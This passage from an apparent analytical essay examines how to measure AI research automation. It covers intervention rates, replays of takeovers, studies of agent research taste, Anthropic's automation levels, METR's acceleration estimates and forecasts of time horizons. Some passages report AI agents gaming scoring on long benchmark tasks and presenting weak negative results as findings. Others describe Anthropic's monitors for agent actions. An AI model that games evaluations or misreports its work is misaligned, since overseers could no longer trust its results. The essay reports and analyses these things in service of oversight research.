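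Planted errors can also help a laboratory tell whether an intervention rate fell because people became less attentive. If people still catch 80% of the planted errors, inattention is an unlikely explanation. If that share has dropped from 80% to 40%, the laboratory should not treat the lower intervention rate as progress.

### Errors that come to light later

Some missed errors show up later, when a colleague reports a bug, someone undoes a change to the code, or a second team can't reproduce a result. A laboratory can trace these errors back to the sessions that caused them and add them to its count of missed errors. Collecting the records takes little effort because most already exist.

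They also cover what session logs leave out, since the logs end before later problems appear. The logs, in turn, contain many of the errors that someone caught and fixed before committing the code, which means saving it to a project's permanent history. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that earlier measurements of errors in AI-written code could not detect these early corrections. Combining the two sources would give a fuller count than either alone.

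Recent work looks better by this measure because people have had less time to find its errors. To compare two months fairly, the laboratory should use the same waiting period for both, such as counting errors reported within 90 days of delivery. It will then have no figure for the latest three months. It also has to check the reason for each reversal, since people also undo good work when plans change.

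The larger problem is that some research errors are never found. If an agent's mistake makes a useless idea look promising, someone will probably build on the idea and discover the mistake. But when a mistake makes a good idea look useless, the team drops the idea and has no reason to return to it. Later bug reports will therefore badly undercount this second kind of error, and may miss almost all of them. The only practical way to find out how common these errors are is to recheck a random sample of negative results.

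### How Google replayed its takeovers

Sampling and planted errors help count mistakes that people missed. A laboratory has to ask what would have happened without the interventions to find out how many were unnecessary. Google's car project did this for its first disengagement report in California, which covered September 2014 to November 2015.

Google's cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. The company reported 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles. In 272 of these, the car had detected a failure in its own technology. In the other 69, test drivers took over for safety. Google replayed such takeovers in a simulator that started from what the car had recorded on the road. The simulator predicted what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, and where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would have gone.

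In 13 of the 69 takeovers, the simulated car hit something. Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) quotes Chris Urmson, the project's head of engineering, as saying that two of these "simulated contacts" involved traffic cones and that another driver's recklessness caused three. Eight of the 13 happened in about 53,000 miles in late 2014, and five in about 370,000 miles in 2015. The average distance between simulated contacts rose from about 6,600 miles to 74,000, an 11-fold improvement. With so few events, the true improvement could have been anywhere from 3-fold to 43-fold, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

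This is better evidence of progress than the number of takeovers, because a cautious driver's early takeover adds to the simulated contacts only if the car would have hit something. The other 56 takeovers were not necessarily mistakes. A driver can't run a simulation before deciding, and a one-in-five chance of hitting something is a good reason to take the wheel. Likewise, a laboratory that replays its interventions should use the results to interpret its intervention rate, and never to criticise people for stepping in.

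The method has limits even for cars. The result depends on how well the simulator predicts other drivers. Because a replay begins with a takeover, it also can't find dangers that the test driver failed to notice.

### Why replay is harder in research

Research agents are easier to replay than cars in one respect, because the real agent can continue from a saved copy of the project, without any need to simulate pedestrians. In the first section's example, the researcher told the agent to restore the original batch size. A replay without that instruction would show whether the agent would have noticed the difference in batch size itself when it compared the two runs.

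But a language model may act differently each time, so one replay is weak evidence. If the agent fails to correct the batch size in seven replays out of ten, the researcher's message was probably necessary, but the 95% interval for the chance of failure runs from 35% to 93%. Ten replays may be practical for a four-hour ablation, but not for a training run that occupies thousands of chips for a month. Interventions are most valuable in runs of that size.

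The outcome of a replay is also harder to judge in research than in driving. A simulated car either hits something or doesn't, usually within seconds. A research project can end with a plausible table that takes an expert a day to check, and the expert may miss the error for the same reasons as anyone else. The laboratory must also decide how long to run the replay. An agent might miss a mistake today but discover it next week, when a later result looks strange. If the replay stops at the end of the session, the intervention will look necessary even though it may only have saved a week of work.

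A replay also leaves out other people. A colleague might have pointed out the problem the next morning, or the agent might have stopped to ask a question that nobody in the replay can answer. Some actions are too dangerous to repeat outside an isolated copy, such as overwriting the original model, which the researcher refused to allow in an earlier example. And if the laboratory has since changed the model, the software around it or the data, the replay will test a different agent from the one the person corrected.

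A laboratory could reduce the cost by replaying only as far as the next decision that would be expensive to reverse. In the batch size example, it could stop when the agent is about to launch the full run and check the configuration. This would work well for errors that are visible in a file but poorly for a doubtful research direction, because two experienced researchers might disagree about whether the agent was wrong even after seeing the result.

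## Whether fewer interventions mean that research is being automated

Even if a laboratory counts interventions consistently, holds the mix of tasks constant and looks for missed errors, a halved intervention rate may not mean that its agents are doing much more of the research. It would mean that they need less help with the work people give them. But the remaining interventions may be the valuable ones, and people may make the most important decisions before a session starts or after it ends.

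### A five-minute steer

A single message led to more than fifty experiments in *When does autoresearch need a human?*, a study by Prolific, which recruits research participants. Claude Opus 4.7 had to train a small language model on pairs of responses so that it would favour the better one in each pair. The agent worked in a loop called autoresearch, in which it changed the training script, ran it for about ten minutes, checked the score and decided whether to keep the change. The score was the share of unseen pairs on which the trained model agreed with the dataset's labels. An untrained model scores 0.500 by definition.

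In about eight hours, the loop got through 50 experiments, five of which failed before the agent could run them. It settled on a recipe that scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training. The researchers then spent about five minutes opening a new session with the same model, giving it the results and asking it to review them and propose something the loop had not explored. The agent suggested using only pairs in which one response was clearly better, and using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It wrote the code, ran the training and then tried a larger version unprompted.

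Prolific then had 305 people make 1,507 comparisons between the models' responses, without knowing which model had written which.

| Recipe | Source | Score | Preferred to the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The loop, default settings | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2–61.0) |
| B | The loop, final best | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2–60.8) |
| C | The new session | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6–74.2) |
| D | The new session, larger version | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9–67.9) |

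Only the recipes from the new session clearly beat the untrained model, and D barely did. C's win rate was about 14 percentage points higher than B's, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 26 points. D's was about 8 points higher than B's, which could be due to chance.

The researchers had supplied no technical idea. The agent itself had mentioned LoRA after the tenth experiment but never tried it in the next forty. Most intervention counts would miss the researchers' message because it opened a new session, and opening requests don't count. If a laboratory treated both stages as one task, it would count the message as a single correction of a stuck agent.

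The experiment was small, with one run of the loop, one model and one task. Prolific did not test which part of the message mattered. It also did not try a loop that automatically prompts the agent to take stock at intervals, which it names as the obvious next experiment. If automatic prompts worked as well as the person's message, the agent had needed a reminder more than human judgement, and a developer could remove the need for the intervention with one line of instructions. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in finding that people matter.

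Interventions can differ greatly in value, but a count gives them all the same weight. Suppose people intervene 100 times in a month. Ninety are reminders that save six minutes of work each, and ten change the direction of a project and save 20 hours each. If a better agent no longer needs the reminders, the count falls by 90%. But the remaining ten interventions account for 200 of the original 209 hours saved, so the laboratory depends on its researchers almost as much as before. If the agent instead learned to change direction by itself but still needed the reminders, the count would fall by only 10%.

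A laboratory could take a random sample of interventions and ask reviewers to estimate how much work each one saved. These estimates would be rough, but they would easily distinguish six minutes of work from 20 hours.

### Decisions outside the session

An intervention log starts after someone has decided what to ask the agent for. In the duplicate-filter example, the researcher decided that the filter was worth testing, and somebody will later decide whether a gain of half a point on a test justifies using it. An agent that ran the whole ablation without help would have made neither decision.

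Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when agents have to make more of these judgements. They took the central research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and full web access to write a publishable paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

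The agents did all the engineering without human help, so an intervention log of that work would have been empty. The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but ruled them out using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They had AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. These reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

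Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that AI can do research without any intervention and still produce work that nobody would want to publish.

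Choosing between possible projects is also hard for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains only 92 pairs, chosen because the researchers were highly confident about them. Another human researcher would agree with their judgments an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, any score from about 40% to 60% is consistent with guessing, so Fable 5 may have done no better than chance.

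Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, compared models' choices of what to study next with those of papers' authors. They did not treat the authors' choices as correct, because a model that disagrees with experts is not necessarily wrong. They found that different models departed from the authors' preferences in some of the same ways, so a laboratory that let many agents choose their own projects might get less variety than it expected.

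Researchers disagree about which part of scientific judgement the models lack. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 proposals in four fields, written by six models from the literature up to 2025, with what those fields published in 2026. The models adopted the fields' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that people went on to use. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the opposite in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

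The best evidence in the models' favour comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which gave models eight fixed research problems. A separate agent wrote all the code, so coding skill could not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than the best human expert on each problem, who needed 2.3 times as much computing power to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

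These results are easier to reconcile if models are better at judgements they can check. In *TasteVal*, the model learned from each experiment before designing the next. The models in *IdeaTaste* got no such feedback, and they scored well only if they anticipated what people would publish, which could penalise a good idea that nobody else had. The scoring probably isn't the whole explanation, because in blind review experts rated AI proposals worst when no human paper shared their ideas. If this pattern holds, people will need to steer agents less within a session well before they can stop choosing which problems the agents work on.

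### Delegating larger questions

One reply to this objection is that people are handing over larger questions, so decisions once made before a session are now made during it. *When AI builds itself*, a paper from Anthropic, compares this to an employee's career, which starts with specified fixes, moves on to broad goals and eventually includes deciding what is worth doing. The company says that in engineering, people now give Claude a goal but no longer need to give it the method. For example, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

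An intervention rate can miss this kind of progress. Suppose a researcher used to plan 40 ablations herself, each taking four human-equivalent hours, and corrected the agent once in each. Now she asks one broad question, the agent plans the same 40 ablations, and she still corrects it 40 times. The rate is 0.25 interventions per hour in both cases, although the agent has taken over the planning. Dropping the 40 opening requests doesn't lower the rate because they never counted as interventions. A laboratory can record this change by labelling each request as a specified task, a goal or an open question, and reporting the share of hours in each group.

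Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions, from January to March 2026, when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model from November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than its researchers. The rise is more informative because every model was tested on the same moments, though the judge was also a Claude model.

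In another test, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

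Research could become faster without becoming autonomous if people still had to choose every project. Anthropic argues that agents could speed up research greatly even if they never learn to choose good problems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be true, but even this routine improvement requires someone to notice when an approach has stopped working, which the agent in Prolific's loop did not do.

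### Anthropic's automation levels

Anthropic's September 2026 figures describe the company's work as a whole, so they cover more of the research than a session log does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people and software oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

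The first measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work to full autonomy. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but none was fully autonomous.

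Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

The ratings therefore depend on what Claude could find in the documents. A researcher who repairs an agent's code may leave little trace in Slack, so Claude could mistake a collaboration for work it led. Having people rate even 40 randomly chosen categories would show whether Claude tends to rate its own role too highly.

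Ratings on a scale can also jump when the change they measure is gradual. Suppose researchers corrected the agent five times per task in February and twice in August. If the rater considers work "led" by AI when it needs fewer than three corrections, the whole category of work moves up a level, but with a limit of one it doesn't move. Anthropic's figures imply that roughly two-thirds of its work was collaborative in August, and much of that work could be close to the next level or far from it. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't mean that people give 26 times less help.

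An intervention rate and a level rating would often respond differently to the same change.

| Change | Intervention rate | Level rating |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs three corrections per task instead of six | Halves | May stay the same |
| The agent plans a project that a person used to plan | May stay the same | Probably rises |
| People stop delegating a kind of work and do it themselves | Loses those sessions, so it could even fall | Falls |
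| People check the work less carefully | Falls | May rise, if the rater sees fewer corrections |
| The laboratory switches to a more generous AI rater | Stays the same, unless the model also classifies interventions | Rises |

The level rating is better for judging how much of the research has moved to AI, because it includes work that people never delegate. The intervention rate is better for tracking small changes in supervision, and it relies more on recorded events than on broad judgement. A laboratory with both measures for each category of work could check one against the other. For example, if Claude "led" a category in which people still corrected it every hour, the laboratory should read the sessions to find out why the measures disagree.

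Anthropic's oversight figures measure something different. A monitor checks agents' actions before they happen and can block or change them. In August, it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines work that agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to a person.

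Most of this oversight involves no human action, so it would not appear in a count of human interventions. The low share of blocked actions is weak evidence that agents behave well, because the share depends on how finely Anthropic divides work into decisions and on how many harmful actions the monitor misses.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress

If agents were automating research, we might expect it to go faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic, with far more access than outsiders usually get. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

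Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although the companies it evaluates let it use their models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

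That interval leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. With other reasonable choices, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but not necessarily a doubling.

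METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic's redactions hide much of the reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

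According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". This fits Anthropic's own ratings, in which none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic's progress may therefore have doubled while its researchers were still involved in every kind of work it measured.

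### Why autonomy and speed can diverge

In a ten-day project, writing code might take four days, waiting for training runs another four, and making decisions and checking results the remaining two. If an agent writes the code ten times faster but needs a correction every few minutes, the project takes 6.4 days. If another agent needs no corrections but works at the old speed, the project still takes ten days, though the researcher can do something else during four of them. The agent that speeds up the project is therefore not the one that codes autonomously.

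Even if the code took no time at all, the project would still take six days. This is Amdahl's law, from computing. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

With *p* = 0.4, the speed-up can never exceed 1.67, however good the agent becomes at coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, with human review becoming the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

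The same thing happens when researchers' output outruns the computing power available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. Doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if the computing power for experiments stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Two laboratories with equally autonomous agents could therefore progress at quite different speeds if one can run more experiments.

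Tadepalli uses this model to challenge METR's 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli is concerned with the compute used to test ideas. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute. Counting the growth in compute for testing ideas separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means, since Anthropic may have added some of this compute only because AI had made it more useful.

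Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the other direction, from faster progress to faster researchers. Better models come from improved methods and more training compute, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Those improvements depend on labour and experiment compute. If the two matter about equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she suggests that labour may now be sped up about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.

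Employees' own estimates also vary widely. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that researchers' effective output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree. A laboratory can therefore merge eight times as much code while output per researcher rises perhaps two to four times and overall progress speeds up by even less.

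According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how closely METR examined computing power or human review.

Limited time for human review can also affect the intervention rate directly. If agents produce twice as much work for the same reviewers, the laboratory can let finished work wait, which slows the research but probably has little effect on the rate. Or it can have reviewers spend half as much time on each result, which avoids the delay but probably lowers the rate because they miss more errors.

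## Forecasting from intervention rates

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the intervention rate might show whether it is on course. To forecast from the rate, a laboratory needs a model that connects plentiful short tasks with rare long ones. The simplest model assumes that a problem is equally likely to arise in every hour of work.

### A constant rate and its half-life

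Suppose an agent fails or needs a person at a constant rate of *h* times per human-equivalent hour. (The earlier formulas called this rate *R*.) Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours unaided is

unaided success = *e*^(−*ht*)

The chance of success falls to 50% at a task length of ln 2 / *h*, or about 0.69 / *h*. With *h* = 0.1, that length is 6.9 hours, and the agent succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, 45% of eight-hour tasks and 2% of 40-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

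This *h* differs slightly from a published intervention rate because unaided success also requires a correct result, and several interventions in one task count as only one failure.

Ord proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), after studying METR's tests of agents on 170 tasks. The model comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in any minute, however long it has already worked, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in any minute, however old it is. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and the agent has to get them all right. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

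The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model also predicts that an agent completing half of all 40-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

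People did not fit the model as well. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate predicts 0.4%. People may be better at recovering from their mistakes, but the data also mix people of different ability, which would have a similar effect.

More recent experiments partly support a constant rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) ran 10,664 trials on tasks of adjustable length and compared three shapes of decline. Constant-rate decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff shape, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. Someone who had seen only the shorter tasks in those cases would not have seen the drop coming.

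### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the corresponding measure of capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives it for 50% and 80% success. METR has the agent attempt each task several times, then fits a curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If agents fail at a constant rate, this is also their half-life.

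The horizon has grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that it is now about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. Faisal also reports that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, around the middle of 2027. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* extrapolated a slower trend and put the one-month mark between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

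METR has repeatedly run out of hard tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, it could report only a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and Anthropic quotes METR as saying this was the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Successes on long tasks also need checking, because some agents have exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers examined successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR has since added longer tasks, but the earlier limit makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

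Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI systems either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for them. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecast based on the first increase would have been too optimistic about the second.

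The time horizon also does not fully specify how much an agent may spend. In a note on the "expenditure horizon", an alternative for problems with a continuous score, METR explains that this matters when an agent is still improving after it has cost as much as a person would. Spending limits can affect intervention rates too, because an agent with ten times the computing budget may use trial and error to solve a problem it would otherwise have brought to a researcher.

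### Fitting the model to OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's November figures give unaided success on two groups of tasks in March and October. The table converts these figures to constant rates, using three and six hours as the typical task lengths.

| Tasks | *h* in March | *h* in October | Half-life in March | Half-life in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 0.49 | 0.26 | 1.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
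| Four to eight hours | 0.34 | 0.17 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours |

The rate roughly halved in seven months in both groups. But the two rows would agree if the rate were constant, and they don't. This is the gap noted earlier between the 21% predicted for the longer tasks from October's shorter ones and the 35% that OpenAI reports.

Selective delegation could explain the whole gap. Suppose agents would succeed at 21% of all six-hour tasks, but researchers don't delegate the 40% that they can see the agents would fail. The agents then succeed at 35% of the tasks they receive (0.21 / 0.6).

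The choice of three and six hours probably matters less. The gap would disappear only if the longer tasks averaged just 1.35 times the length of the shorter ones, such as 4.7 hours against 3.5. If people delegate more short tasks than long ones, both averages would be below the midpoints, but their ratio would stay near two. Errors in the time estimates, however, would bring the averages closer together, because some tasks estimated at six hours would really take three.

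Classifier error alone is a weaker explanation, because the classifier would have to be inaccurate and getting worse. For a constant rate to produce both figures in each month, the classifier would have to count as unaided successes about 12% of the tasks that went wrong or needed help in March, and 32% in October. Smaller errors could still account for part of the gap.

The remaining possibility is that the rate isn't constant. Analysts often describe this with a Weibull curve:

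unaided success = *e*^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The curve through OpenAI's two October figures has *k* = 0.44. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of leading models that found values of *k* between 0.6 and 0.9. After that analysis, Ord concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

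Zhao shows that curves like these cannot establish that an agent becomes safer as it works. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, so most of the tasks still running after a long time are easy. The average failure rate then falls even if the rate within each task is constant or rising. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Repeating the same tasks helps distinguish between the explanations. If every six-hour task has a 35% chance of success, an agent will succeed twice in a row on about 12% of them. If it instead always succeeds at 35% of the tasks and never at the rest, it will succeed twice on 35%. Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the rate falls within a task. The results for several leading models suggested that it rises.

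That reading assumes the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption by giving a small open model chains of arithmetic with checkable steps. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause most of the difference. Research differs from arithmetic, but a long project also starts with more files and instructions, so its first hour could be harder too.

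### Why OpenAI's half-life is so far below METR's horizon

A half-life of three or four hours is less than a tenth of METR's working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds a larger gap. Estimates of METR's horizon based on models' benchmark scores are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research.

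Messy work is probably part of the reason, since METR's tests found that agents did worse on less structured tasks of the same length. But the two scales may also measure human time differently. When METR tried agents on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched the rates expected from the contractors' times. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a three-hour task at OpenAI could be a task of 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale, and that difference alone could explain most of the gap.

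A person can also step in when the agent didn't need help, so a run that would have succeeded unaided no longer counts as unaided. This cannot happen in METR's tests. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence against using METR's horizon in forecasts of unaided research, but weaker evidence that the benchmark mismeasures capability.

### From six hours to a week

The difference between the models' predictions seems modest at six hours but is very large at 40. The next table gives the predicted share of week-long tasks that agents would complete unaided. The last column assumes that the underlying rate keeps halving every seven and a half months until OpenAI's target date.

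| Assumption | October 2026 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, from the shorter tasks | 0.003% | 12% |
| Constant rate, from the longer tasks | 0.09% | 23% |
| Rate that falls during a task (*k* = 0.44) | 9% | 61% |
| Agents never need help with 32% of tasks, and need it 0.53 times an hour on the rest | 32% | 33% |

All four October predictions come from the same two percentages, yet they differ by a factor of about 10,000. The last two assumptions fit both percentages exactly, but only because each has as many adjustable numbers as there are percentages to fit. They also give different forecasts for later years. The fourth barely changes by 2028 because it holds the share of trouble-free tasks at 32%. The same calculation gives 12% for March 2026, so the share may well keep growing.

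A laboratory would learn more by delegating 50 randomly chosen week-long tasks than by collecting more data on short tasks, which would not settle the question. It would expect no successes under either constant rate, about 4 or 5 if the rate falls during a task, and 16 if a third of tasks are trouble-free. Judging 50 large pieces of work would be expensive, but the laboratory would be measuring the success rate on week-long tasks instead of extrapolating it from shorter ones.

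### Two dates are not a trend

The forecast for 2028 also extrapolates over time, and OpenAI's comparison supports this second extrapolation even less, because it has only two points, March and October, and many curves fit both. The rate for the shorter tasks could halve every seven and a half months and never reach zero, but a rate that falls by the same amount each month fits equally well and reaches zero in June 2027, which is absurd. The whole improvement could also have come from one new model in the summer, in which case there is no steady pace to project.

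Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If each percentage for the shorter tasks came from 500 independent tasks, the 95% interval for the halving time would run from about 6 to 10 months. With 50 tasks each, it would run from 4 months to more than three years. If OpenAI published the rate for every month from March to October, readers could at least tell whether it fell steadily or in a single drop.

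Even METR's much longer record gives different doubling times for different periods. The original study estimated a doubling time of 207 days for models since 2019. According to Metavert, METR's current fit for models after 2023 gives 129 days. *METR Time Horizons* describes the change as a rise from about 3-fold to about 10-fold growth a year, and predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Over the 17 months to March 2028, 3-fold annual growth would multiply a horizon by 5, and 10-fold growth by 26.

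METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made a safety judgement that depended on the time-horizon trend, and METR extrapolated that trend only six months ahead. It deliberately assumed fast progress and still said it could not rule out a break in the trend. A laboratory with seven months of intervention data has little basis for forecasting more than six months ahead.

### Did disengagements forecast driverless cars?

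California's records can be used to test this kind of forecast. Waymo's distance per disengagement grew from 5,596 miles in 2017 to 29,945 in 2020, an average of 75% a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 52,000 miles in 2021, but Waymo reported roughly 8,000 that year, when it changed its vehicle and moved into San Francisco. Its driverless service there still grew large.

The rates did not predict which company would last, either. In 2022 Cruise drove 96,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 17,000, but Cruise's driverless service collapsed after its October 2023 crash, while Waymo's kept growing. Two companies are not enough to prove that disengagement trends are useless, and a company whose drivers took over every mile was not close to removing them. But past that early stage, the trend was a poor guide to when a service would start or whether it would survive.

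A falling intervention rate doesn't show that an agent can safely work alone, partly because safety depends on rare, severe failures, while most interventions correct common, minor ones. Suppose researchers intervene 0.2 times an hour, and one intervention in 10,000 prevents a severe failure, such as the loss of the only copy of a trained model. They would then prevent one severe failure every 50,000 hours. If a new agent made 90% fewer ordinary mistakes but was just as likely to cause a severe failure, the intervention rate would fall to about 0.02 an hour, which would seem to support removing the supervisor. But a laboratory that ran the agent unsupervised for a million hours a year would still have about 20 severe failures a year.

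To show with 95% confidence that severe events are rarer than one per 50,000 hours, the laboratory would need about 150,000 hours without one. It can reduce what it has to prove by keeping backups and limiting permissions, so that fewer mistakes are severe. It can also remove supervision one kind of task at a time, starting where mistakes are easy to undo. Those decisions need separate evidence, since a forecast of the ordinary intervention rate is of little help in making them.

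### A procedure for forecasting

A useful forecast is short-term and falsifiable. Suppose that in December 2026 a laboratory with a rate of 0.26 interventions per human-equivalent hour wants to forecast its rate for July 2027.

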